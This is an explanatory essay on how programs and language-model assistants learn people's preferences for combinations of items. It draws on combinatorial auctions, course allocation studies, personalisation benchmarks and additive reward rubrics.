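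One test used 17 objects, which form 136 pairs. The researchers hid the positions of some objects and had the system predict their shelves from where the person had put the rest. Errors increased as they hid more objects, because the system had fewer ratings from which to infer the person's preferences. Choosing among six shelves at random would be right about one time in six. In another example, the system correctly inferred that a person would use four shelves. It still used four when five were available, and with only two or three it regrouped the objects to respect as many of the person's preferences as possible.

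The system learned from people which objects go together, but its designers chose to have it rate only pairs. Pair ratings can't represent a wish to keep tea, mugs and biscuits together only if all three fit on one shelf. They work well in the more common case where each person has a few private habits and shares the rest with many others. A current language model could probably give a robot the shared habits, so the robot would need to watch its owner mainly to learn the private ones.

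People often store both substitutes and complements together, so a shared shelf is not evidence that two items are complements in particular. Many people keep two brands of loose tea, which are substitutes, side by side, and also keep tea next to the teapot, which is its complement. A robot that only tidies can treat both pairs alike.

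## Learning by asking: auctions, course allocation and language-model proxies

A robot that watches a shelf can't tell whether the things on it are complements or substitutes, but it could ask its owner whether she would still want loose tea if the teapot broke. A learner that can ask questions doesn't have to wait for someone to make an informative choice.

Choosing which bundles to ask about can save a great deal of data. Zhang's method, for example, uses about 15 million random bundles to predict with 90% accuracy which combinations of 100 items are worthless, when that depends only on the individual items and pairs they contain. A learner that could choose the bundles would ask about each item and each pair, and after 5,050 answers it would make no mistakes. Random sampling may need fewer than 15 million bundles, but the saving comes entirely from choosing the bundles, since both learners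 see what each one is worth. The comparison assumes that people can answer 5,050 questions accurately.

### Bidding on bundles

In a combinatorial auction, buyers bid on bundles of items. Someone who wants a pair of shoes but has to bid on each shoe separately may win only one, and a single bid of $10 for the pair avoids this risk. The auctioneer looks for the division of the goods with the highest total value to the bidders, so he needs to know how much they value different bundles. But 20 items form about a million bundles, too many for a bidder to write down a value for each.

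An auctioneer, or a program acting for the bidder, can ask her two kinds of question. In a value query, she says what a particular bundle is worth to her. In a demand query, she is given a bundle and a list of prices, and says whether she is happy with that bundle at those prices. If she isn't, she names one she would rather have. Someone who can't explain which jackets go with which trousers may still be able to answer both kinds of question, because she only has to judge particular outfits.

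Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, took methods for questioning bidders from learning theory, which studies how a program can learn an unknown function. Learning theorists often let the program ask whether its current hypothesis is entirely correct and receive a counterexample if it isn't. Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, call such questions quite unnatural for eliciting preferences. A demand query, which asks a bidder which bundle she would buy at given prices, can replace them. If the program prices every bundle at its current estimate of the bundle's value to her, any bundle she would profit from buying is one that the program has undervalued.

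### Trimming a bundle

The program builds a list of valued bundles, and values any other bundle by the best listed one inside it. Suppose a customer values a pair of shoes at 10 and has no use for a hat. The list starts empty, so every price is 0. The program asks whether she is happy with nothing at these prices, and she says she would rather have the left shoe, the right shoe and the hat. She includes the hat because it is free. The program then finds out which of the three items matter:

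1. It asks what all three are worth, and she says 10.
2. It removes the left shoe. The right shoe and hat are worth 0, so it puts the left shoe back.
3. It removes the right shoe. The left shoe and hat are worth 0, so it puts the right shoe back.
4. It removes the hat. The two shoes are still worth 10, so it leaves the hat out.

The program adds the pair to its list with a value of 10. At the new prices, any bundle containing the pair costs 10 and every other bundle is free. No bundle is now worth more to her than its price, so she has no objection and the program stops.

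Nobody told the program that the shoes were complements, and the method works just as well when the complementarity is weaker. The diner who would pay $10 for a steak, $10 for the wine and $40 for both might first ask for both. Once the program has priced the pair at $40, she will ask for the steak alone, which is still free, and then for the wine. The finished list has three entries, and subtracting the two single values from the value of the pair gives the interaction term of $20.

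With n items, each entry on the list takes one demand query, one value query for the whole bundle, and up to n more value queries. For the committee chair who needs any three of five members, this means ten demand queries and at most 60 value queries. But "any 10 of 20" has 184,756 entries and could take almost 3.9 million value queries, or more than a year at ten seconds each. A customer who wants 50 different pairs of things, and values each pair separately, would need more than a thousand trillion entries, because every combination of pairs is worth more than the smaller combinations inside it. Other methods do better on some of these preferences, but Nisan and Segal's result rules out a method that is fast for all of them.

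The program can correct some careless answers but not others. If the customer says by mistake that the hat adds a little to the pair, the program lists the three items together, and a later demand query will show that it has undervalued the pair. If she says by mistake that the left shoe and hat are worth 10 without the right shoe, the program drops the right shoe. It then finds that the left shoe alone is worth 0, so it keeps the hat and lists the left shoe and hat together at 10. The program cannot correct this overvaluation, because adding entries to the list can only raise the value of a bundle.

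### Proxies that guess

An auctioneer can divide goods well without knowing everything about the bidders' preferences. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) use an auction in which each bidder has a proxy, a program that questions her and bids for her. The auctioneer collects each proxy's current list of values, works out the best division, and sets prices equal to the listed values. Each proxy then checks whether its bidder is satisfied and, if she isn't, updates its list for another round.

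Huang and colleagues compared the classical list-building proxy with three language-model proxies. The table shows how many times each proxy had to consult its bidder before the division reached 75% of the maximum total value.

| Proxy | What it does | Consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Trims bundles one item at a time | 10 |
| Model chooses questions | Decides whether to accept the offer, ask for a value or ask a demand query | About 10 |
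| Model also guesses | Estimates the value of every bundle it has not asked about | 4 |
| Model also asks an open question | Starts with one question in ordinary language | 2 |

The "five times fewer queries" that Huang and colleagues report means 2 queries instead of 10 to reach 75% of the value of the best division. When the model only chose the questions, it did no better than the classical procedure, so the improvement came from its guesses and from the open-ended question. The proxies that guessed reduced every guess by a quarter to avoid bidding more than a bundle was worth to the bidder.

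A fourth design used the open question and the language model's guesses for the first ten rounds, then switched to the classical procedure and gradually phased out the guesses. It got close to the bidder's values sooner than the classical proxy did, but took about ten more consultations to learn them exactly.

These auctions were small, with three bidders and six items each, such as tablets and headphones, jars of jam, or scooters and bicycles. The guessing proxies queried the model separately about nearly every bundle. This is feasible with six items, which form 64 bundles, but 20 items would require about a million calls.

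The 27 bidders were also simulated. A language model wrote a description of each one, including dollar values for some bundles and a rule for valuing others that took account of complements and substitutes. It then answered the proxy's questions from that description. The same model, GPT-4o mini, played both the bidders and their proxies, which might partly explain why a proxy's guesses about which items go together matched its bidder's answers. Huang and colleagues found that a model from another company gave bundles similar values when given the same descriptions. This suggests that different models interpret a description in much the same way, but real bidders don't answer from a written description.

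The simulated bidders' values for complements could be inconsistent. One bidder, a digital artist called Cecilia, was supposed to pay 20% to 30% extra for compatible items, but her description values a tablet at $600, a stylus at $120 and the two together at $720, which is exactly their sum. When the model valued the tablet with an older compatible stylus, it added $600 and $80, then took off 10% because the stylus was not the better version. The result was $612, which is less than the $680 the two items were worth separately.

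### When the form has a place for combinations

Universities face a similar problem when they allocate places on popular courses, although no money changes hands. Two courses may cover the same material, which makes them substitutes, or one may make the other more useful. *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2016) describes a laboratory test of a new allocation system in which 132 Wharton MBA students reported their real preferences among 25 real courses.

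The students gave each course they wanted a value from 1 to 100. They could also tick any two courses and enter an adjustment, a positive or negative number that the system added to the value of every schedule containing both. This let them report the interaction term for a pair directly, but they made little use of it. The courses formed 300 pairs, and the average student entered 1.08 adjustments, split almost equally between complements and substitutes. At least half of the students entered none.

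Perhaps they had few such preferences to report. To check the reports, Budish and Kessler asked each student to choose between up to 19 pairs of schedules. The reports correctly predicted 84% of the choices. Predictions were about 15 percentage points more likely to be wrong when only the lower-rated schedule had a class every day from Monday to Thursday. Some students evidently liked an evenly spread week, but they could not express this by adjusting pairs because it concerns the whole schedule. The finding rests on only 15 wrong predictions, but it suggests that students had preferences for combinations that the form did not capture.

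Students could report other preferences, but doing so was tedious. A student who wanted at most one of five similar courses had to enter ten adjustments and had ten minutes for the whole form. Predictions that were affected by adjustments were no less accurate than the others, so students who reported combinations seem to have reported them fairly well. It is therefore more likely that students under-reported their preferences for combinations than that they had none. The experiment can't show how much they left out, because 19 choices reveal little about a student's ranking of roughly 50,000 possible schedules.

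The students also had trouble putting numbers on their preferences. Their reports usually ranked two schedules correctly when the order of their course values was enough to decide the ranking. When the ranking depended on how large the values were, the chance of a wrong prediction rose by about 21 percentage points. This suggests that answers to value queries, which ask for such numbers, may be unreliable. Choosing between two schedules is easier. These choices provide no scale, so they may not reveal whether two courses are complements, but a student's ranking is enough for a university that only wants to give her the best available schedule.

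### One statement in place of twenty answers

*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) therefore added comparisons to the form. A program learns from the student's reported values, then picks pairs of schedules and asks her to choose one from each pair. In simulations, ten such questions raised the average value of students' schedules by 7% to 11%.

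In a later version, the student writes a single statement in her own words and a language model answers the comparisons for her. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that this raised the value of a simulated student's schedule by 19.3% compared with the form alone. When the student answered 20 comparisons herself in the same simulation, the value rose by 14.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the 19.3% figure runs from about 13% to 26%, so the two methods may be equally good, but the statement would save the student from answering 20 questions.

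The language model, acting as the student's proxy, answered about 300 comparisons. Ten neural networks learned from the form and then from these answers, using the noisy-rationality formula to turn differences in value into probabilities. The program chose each comparison by, roughly speaking, pairing one network's top-rated schedule with another's. This concentrates the questions on promising schedules that the networks rate differently. With randomly chosen comparisons, the gain was only about 10%.

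The proxy answered correctly 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That can be enough because independent mistakes tend to cancel out over hundreds of answers, and the researchers trained the networks to limit the influence of wrong answers. In a separate test, they replaced the proxy with a program that made random mistakes. The program raised the value of schedules by 26.5% when it was right 70% of the time, but by only 4% at 60%, and at 55% the schedules were worse than those from the form alone.

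The real proxy thus gained less than a program that made random mistakes and was slightly less accurate. The difference may be due to chance, but systematic mistakes would also explain it. If a student does not mention in their statement that two courses go well together, the proxy may err in the same direction on every comparison that depends on them, and asking it another 300 questions would not help.

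The proxy's performance depended heavily on its instructions, which told it to list the courses in both schedules, the student's opinion of them, any complements, and any substitutes before choosing in each comparison. Without these steps, its accuracy fell from 72% to about 60%, and the gain in value fell from 19.3% to about 3%, a gain that could easily have been chance. The researchers removed all the steps together, so the result doesn't show how much listing the complements alone contributed.

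It also doesn't show that the proxy understood the combinations. In one of the paper's examples of a correct answer, the proxy describes courses 12 and 22 as complements that help significantly when taken together, then a few lines later calls them substitutes that do moderate harm, yet it still chooses the better schedule. The experiments mostly used a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably avoid such contradictions. In a brief trial with a stronger model, accuracy rose above 80% before the researchers stopped because of the cost.

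### Where the complements came from

A better model could still use only what was in the student's statement, and these statements were unusually thorough. The students were simulated too. The researchers gave a language model a list of each student's preferences, including every set of complementary courses and how strongly they interacted. For example, taking any two of four particular courses might raise their combined value by 40%. The researchers told the model to write a three-paragraph statement covering every set of complements and substitutes, and explicitly told it to leave nothing out.

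Soumalias and colleagues also tried shorter statements:

| Length of statement | Proxy's correct answers | Gain in value | Students who got a better schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three full paragraphs | 72% | 19.3% | 74% |
| About 180 words | 72% | 10.4% | 58% |
| About 80 words | 68% | 6.5% | 52% |

The gain from the shortest statements was not statistically significant. The paper's example of such a statement goes through the courses from most to least wanted and mentions no combinations. Shorter statements also leave out other information, so missing complements may not explain the whole decline. But 80 words seems closer to what a busy student would write than three paragraphs listing every interaction, especially since most Wharton students reported no complements on a form that had a place for them.

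The simulation was harder than real life in one respect, because the courses had numbers instead of names and the proxy couldn't guess which ones belonged together. A proxy with access to the names might infer that a statistics course would help with an econometrics course, even if the student hadn't said so. Huang and colleagues' proxies could make such guesses because the items were identified as tablets and styluses. But their simulated bidders' preferences came from the same model that the proxies used, which makes successful guesses less impressive.

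Both studies therefore mainly tested whether a program can use preferences for combinations that somebody had already put into words. Real people may not have put theirs into words, and their answers may be vaguer or less consistent than a language model's. Huang and colleagues leave experiments with human bidders to future work, and Soumalias and colleagues expect careful study before any university adopts their method. Tests with real people are becoming more pressing as researchers consider letting such programs act for them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), which studies language models as stand-ins for people in matching markets, cites Meng's argument that people can delegate important decisions only if the model is faithful to their individual preferences.

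Budish and Kessler's method would suit a trial with real students. Each student would fill in the form and write a statement without being prompted about combinations. A proxy would use the statement to improve her schedule, and she would then choose between the new schedule and the one from the form alone. A second group would also answer a few questions about pairs of courses that a language model had picked as likely to interact, such as whether they would still want econometrics if they couldn't get statistics. If the second group preferred their new schedules more often than the first group did, the questions would have revealed preferences that the students had left unstated. The model would have to pick perhaps only five of the 300 pairs, and students could correct its mistakes.

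## Language-model assistants and the preferences users do not state

The language-model proxies in auctions and course allocation worked from values or statements that someone had already written down. An everyday assistant usually has only past conversations and bookings, plus whatever its language model learned from text. That text shows that people wear shoes in pairs, so the model can order a right shoe with a left one without evidence from a particular customer. But the text can't show that this customer wants a window seat only when she travels alone, so the assistant has to learn that from her.

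An assistant can predict a user's preference correctly from general knowledge or from what it has learned from her behaviour. For example, an assistant that orders taco seasoning with taco shells may have learned nothing from the user. A test of what it has learned from her therefore needs preferences that general knowledge can't predict. If the test is also meant to measure whether the assistant can learn combinations, those preferences must depend on two things at once. Recent benchmarks often meet the first condition, but they are not designed to meet the second.

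### Choosing a tool without a hint

Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, built a test in which general knowledge does not help. Simulated users ask for help in ten domains, such as travel and finance, and the assistant can use any of six tools in each. In the simpler version, each user has one randomly chosen favourite tool per domain. Nine in ten requests describe a task without naming a tool. The rest name a tool, which the assistant should use even if it isn't the user's favourite. Each user makes 500 requests, and after each one the assistant learns only whether it chose correctly. The table shows how often it chose correctly on new requests after those 500.

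| How the assistant chooses | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with no history | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Language model with the user's full record of successes | 53% | 57% | 65% |
| Statistical program, unless the language model finds a named tool | 84% | 87% | 87% |

The language model with no history does no better than guessing. It should get about 25% of requests right, made up of the tenth that name a tool and one in six of the rest. Giving it the full record helps, but a small statistical program makes better use of the same feedback, partly because it is designed to try tools it has little data on.

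The researchers also rewrote some requests to describe something that only one of the six tools could do, this time testing Qwen3-30B on users with less fixed habits. Without the user's history, the model got 24% right when no request had such a hint, and 93% when every request that didn't name a tool had one. With both the hints and the history, it got 74%. Gan and colleagues conclude that there is nothing to learn about the user once her request identifies the tool. This is true, but the hints put the missing preference into the request, so they don't show that the model could have guessed that preference.

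No task in this test requires learning a preference for a combination, because each simulated user's favourite tool depends only on the domain. The statistical program uses the words in a request, so it might learn that a user picks one tool when she mentions travelling alone and another when she mentions her children, but none of the simulated users behaves this way.

### Clues in ordinary conversation

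Real users give more clues to their preferences than whether a choice was right, though rarely on purpose. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish an email may mention in it where she likes to eat. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,000 users who reveal more than 20,000 preferences, mostly in this way. The user later asks a question, and in the multiple-choice version the assistant has to pick, from four reasonable answers, the one that suits her. The researchers discarded questions that a model could answer without seeing the conversations.

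The study tested six OpenAI models, all now at least a year old. GPT-5-Chat chose correctly 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Removing irrelevant conversations made no significant difference, so the errors seem to have come more from interpreting the clues to users' preferences than from finding them. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, reached 54% after training on similar questions.

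General knowledge also seems to mislead the models when a user's preferences are unusual. The researchers had GPT-5 give each simulated user some preferences that fitted the stereotype of such a person and some that went against it. Across all the models, accuracy was 49% for stereotypical preferences, 42% for neutral ones and 33% for those that went against the stereotype. Stereotypes therefore seem to have raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points when they were right and lowered it by about 9 when they were wrong. However, GPT-5 decided which preferences were unusual, and real people may depart from stereotypes in other ways.

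The models did even worse at telling a user's own preferences from other people's, with an accuracy of about 18%, though this figure varied a lot. This mistake matters for combinations too, because if a mother books a window seat whenever she flies with her daughter, the daughter may be the one who likes the view.

Jiang and colleagues wrote each question to test one preference, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can combine two preferences. A single preference can be conditional, as when a user likes a food only in winter, but the benchmark doesn't score such preferences separately.

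### Acting on what the assistant knows

*From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying combinations. In its example, a user who likes spicy food has just had a wisdom tooth out. When she asks for dinner, current agents typically order something spicy, although they can recall the extraction if asked. The paper's benchmark, IBA-Bench, has 6,962 tasks that test whether agents apply what they know. Each agent receives a long simulated history in which something relevant comes up about once in 100 turns. The agent then has to write something, such as a diet plan, or fill in the details of an order or booking. Other language models check the result against hidden requirements, and the score is the share met.

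Given the most relevant passages from the history, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 67% and GPT-5.1 scored 69%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 63% running on DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers' own agent, which searches the history in several ways and plans how to apply what it finds, raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score to 82%. These figures are averages over three judges, who disagreed considerably; their scores for DeepSeek-V3.2 on its own ranged from 58% to 74%. In a separate comparison, every model was better at answering questions about a user's preferences than at carrying out tasks that depended on them.

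The dinner does involve an interaction, since the extraction changes how much she values spicy food. But the agent doesn't have to learn that interaction from the user, because it has already learned from text that spicy food hurts after an extraction. It only has to connect the extraction to the dinner.

The scoring doesn't check that the agent has made such a connection. In one food-delivery task, the user previously liked spicy food but has recently caught a cold. Avoiding spicy food is one of three requirements, alongside Western cuisine and a price range. An agent that ordered mild food for everyone would earn the point for avoiding spicy food without reading about the cold.

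Song and colleagues score each requirement separately and average the results, so the benchmark uses an additive utility function. About 80% of the tasks have at least three requirements. If an agent meets each of three requirements 82% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all three only 55% of the time. A user who needs all three would be much less satisfied than the average suggests.

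### Taking preferences apart

*PREDICT*, by Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), deliberately treats preferences as additive. A language model does a task, compares its attempt with the user's own, and describes preferences that would explain the difference. It can refine these descriptions up to three times. The program also splits compound preferences into parts. For example, "write as if the events could happen with emojis interspersed" becomes one preference for conditional phrasing and another for emojis. The model then rates how well each part fits other examples from the same user, from −2 for a strong contradiction to +2 for strong confirmation. Once it has checked enough examples, the program drops any part with an average rating below 0.25.

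The last two steps could both damage a conditional preference. Suppose the customer who likes window seats only when alone has taken three trips alone and two with her family. The description "books window seats" gets +2 for each trip alone and −2 for each family trip, an average of 0.4, so the program keeps it and would book her a window seat on family trips. If she had taken two trips of each kind, the average would be 0 and the program would drop the preference. "Books window seats when alone" would average 1.2 over the five trips if the model rated the family trips as neutral. But the program could keep this description only if it had not already split it into "books window seats" and "travels alone".

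Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested the method in two settings that would not reveal this problem. In the first, simulated users collect coloured shapes from a grid. Each object is worth +1 for every feature the user likes and −1 for every feature she dislikes, so she cannot like red circles without also liking red things or circles in general. On a scale from 0 (no information about the user) to 100 (her true preferences), the method scored 66 points more than a program that learned to imitate her movements.

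In the second setting, the language model GPT-4o played users with preferences about how to write summaries and emails. This setting made it possible to compare splitting preferences with leaving them whole. On a scale from −2 to +2, splitting scored 0.78 for summaries and 1.10 for emails, while leaving them whole scored 0.81 and 1.09. Splitting gave more consistent results but no clear improvement. The researchers suggest that splitting prevents the model from using more complex preferences. They had also chosen preferences that overlapped as little as possible, so splitting could do little harm.

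Some of the preferences were for a whole format, and these suggest what can be lost by splitting a preference into parts. When a user wanted summaries in the style of a tweet, the program often listed hashtags, emojis and attention-grabbing phrases, although a text can have all three without resembling a tweet. Showing the model the user's earlier summaries worked better, scoring 1.07 against 0.78. These examples preserved the combination even though nobody had described it. Combining the two methods worked best, scoring 1.32.

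### What the assistant writes down

An assistant can't reread everything a user has done, so it often keeps notes. According to *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), user profiles are often either lists of attributes or summaries in ordinary language. A sentence about a user's seat preference can easily include who else is travelling, but the list entry "seat: window" has no place for that. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to keep an ordinary-language summary, and it recorded that one user enjoyed the outdoors in spring but avoided grassy and flowery places because of a pollen allergy.

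Their model reads the history in chunks. At each step it sees only the new chunk and its previous notes, which are limited to about 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. Suppose the first chunk shows the customer choosing a window seat when travelling alone, and the model notes only that she likes window seats. When a later chunk shows her taking an aisle seat beside her sister, she seems to have changed her mind. To learn the real preference, the model would have to note that she was alone before it had any sign that this mattered. Both this benchmark and IBA-Bench include preferences that change over time, and a model that gets good at spotting such changes may mistake a conditional preference for a changed one.

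An assistant that notes a preference without the condition it depends on can also apply that preference where it doesn't belong. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) measures this over-personalisation using profiles built from the anonymised activity of real people. Adding a memory made agents much more efficient, but it increased over-personalisation in some models and reduced it in others.

### A test for combinations

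Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that one personalised choice can fit several claims about a user. Telling these claims apart requires tasks in which they predict different behaviour. For combinations, those tasks should vary how the items are paired while keeping each individual item equally popular.

For example, a simulated user might like black teas (Assam and Ceylon) in heavy mugs and green teas (sencha and longjing) in thin cups. The assistant sees how she reacts to eight of the 16 possible pairings and has to predict the other eight, shown as question marks in the table.

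| | Assam | Ceylon | Sencha | Longjing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown mug (heavy) | ? | likes | ? | dislikes |
| Blue mug (heavy) | likes | ? | dislikes | ? |
| White cup (thin) | ? | dislikes | ? | likes |
| Gold cup (thin) | dislikes | ? | likes | ? |

She has liked each tea, mug and cup once and disliked each once, so an additive learner gives every pairing the same value. It can only guess, and will be right about half the time. A learner that recognises the rule will get all eight right.

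An assistant could still predict this preference from general knowledge if most people prefer black tea in heavy mugs. Half of the simulated users should therefore have the opposite rule. An assistant that relied only on what most people like would then get every prediction right for one half and wrong for the other, again averaging 50%. The researchers should report accuracy separately for each half, because a gap between them would show how much the assistant relied on what is typical.

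The assistant should also have to serve the tea, because the IBA-Bench results suggest it might describe the rule correctly but fail to follow it. Varying the number of pairings it sees would show how much evidence it needs. Real people's preferences are less tidy than these rules, so a final version should use pairings that volunteers chose at home.

### Rewards that score one answer at a time

Developers usually train assistants with a reward model, a neural network that scores an answer to a given request. It can represent preferences for combinations within an answer, for example by giving a high score to a menu whose wine suits the fish. But it normally scores each answer separately, so it can't represent a preference about a set of answers.

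Suppose a user asks for a dinner idea on three evenings in one week. Chilli is worth 10 to her, curry 9 and pasta 8, but a repeat is worth nothing. An assistant that maximises the score of each answer will suggest chilli every time. The scores add up to 30, but the three suggestions are worth only 10 to her, whereas one of each dish would have been worth 27. The reward model can score the three dinners as a bundle if she asks for them all at once, and it can take account of earlier suggestions if she asks in one conversation. The problem arises when she starts a new conversation each evening and the assistant has no record of what it suggested before.

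Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with separate scores of this kind. The model produced eight answers to each question, and each answer received a reward for reflecting the user's preference. Eight copies of one good answer would all have received the full reward. This scoring makes sense when a question has a single correct answer, but it does not reward variety.

To learn that people would rather have chilli and curry in a week than chilli twice, developers would have to ask them to compare sets of answers. Collecting more judgements of single answers would not show this, just as more sales of pairs of shoes would not show how much people value a single shoe.

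Developers can also replace a single overall score with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks one at a time. If the reward is the sum or average of the results, the rubric is additive over its criteria. Suppose the user with the missing tooth wants a Western meal that she can eat and afford. One option is a soft Western meal slightly above her budget, and another is a cheap Western meal that is crunchy and very spicy. Each meets two of the three criteria, so both average two thirds, although the second is useless to her.

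A veto solves this by setting the score to zero if the meal fails an essential criterion, which makes that criterion a perfect complement of all the others. A rubric can also include interaction terms, for example by rewarding a window seat when the user is alone and penalising it when she isn't.

Vetoes have their own drawbacks. If a judge checks each criterion correctly 90% of the time and there are three vetoes, a perfect answer will pass all three only 73% of the time. Early in training, when almost every answer fails something essential, most scores will be zero and the assistant will have little to learn from. Whoever writes the rubric must also already know about the interaction. A language model could write the rule about spicy food and missing teeth from general knowledge, but it would have to learn the one about window seats from the user.

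### Common combinations and private ones

General knowledge solves much of the problem, because many of the combinations people want most strongly are ones almost everyone wants. A language model can list these before observing any choices.

Unusual preferences are worth handling early because nearly every user may have some. Suppose general knowledge is right about 95% of people for each of 100 combinations. If people's exceptions are independent, the average person has five, and only about one person in 170 has none. An assistant that relied on general knowledge would be 95% accurate, but it would repeatedly get a few combinations wrong for nearly every user.

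The drop from 49% to 33% in PersonaMem-v2 is direct evidence that models are worse at serving unusual preferences, though it mostly covers single preferences and models from 2025. Newer models may well score higher on both common and unusual preferences, but the problem will remain unless the gap also closes. I expect a larger gap for combinations, because a model can too easily discount the evidence for them. For example, if a user who usually chooses another seat books an aisle seat on a family trip, the model can mistake this for a change of mind, or assume it was the last seat available.

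A few observations can still overturn a strong expectation. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that a user's choice of seat doesn't depend on who is with her, and each new booking is three times as likely if it does. After three such bookings, the odds move from 19 to 1 against the exception to 27 to 19 in its favour. The assistant only has to be considering the right exception, which general knowledge can also help it find. People's choice of seat might depend on their company, the time of day or the length of the flight, but probably not on the colour of the plane. The next time the user books a trip with her sister, the assistant could then ask whether she wants her usual window seat.
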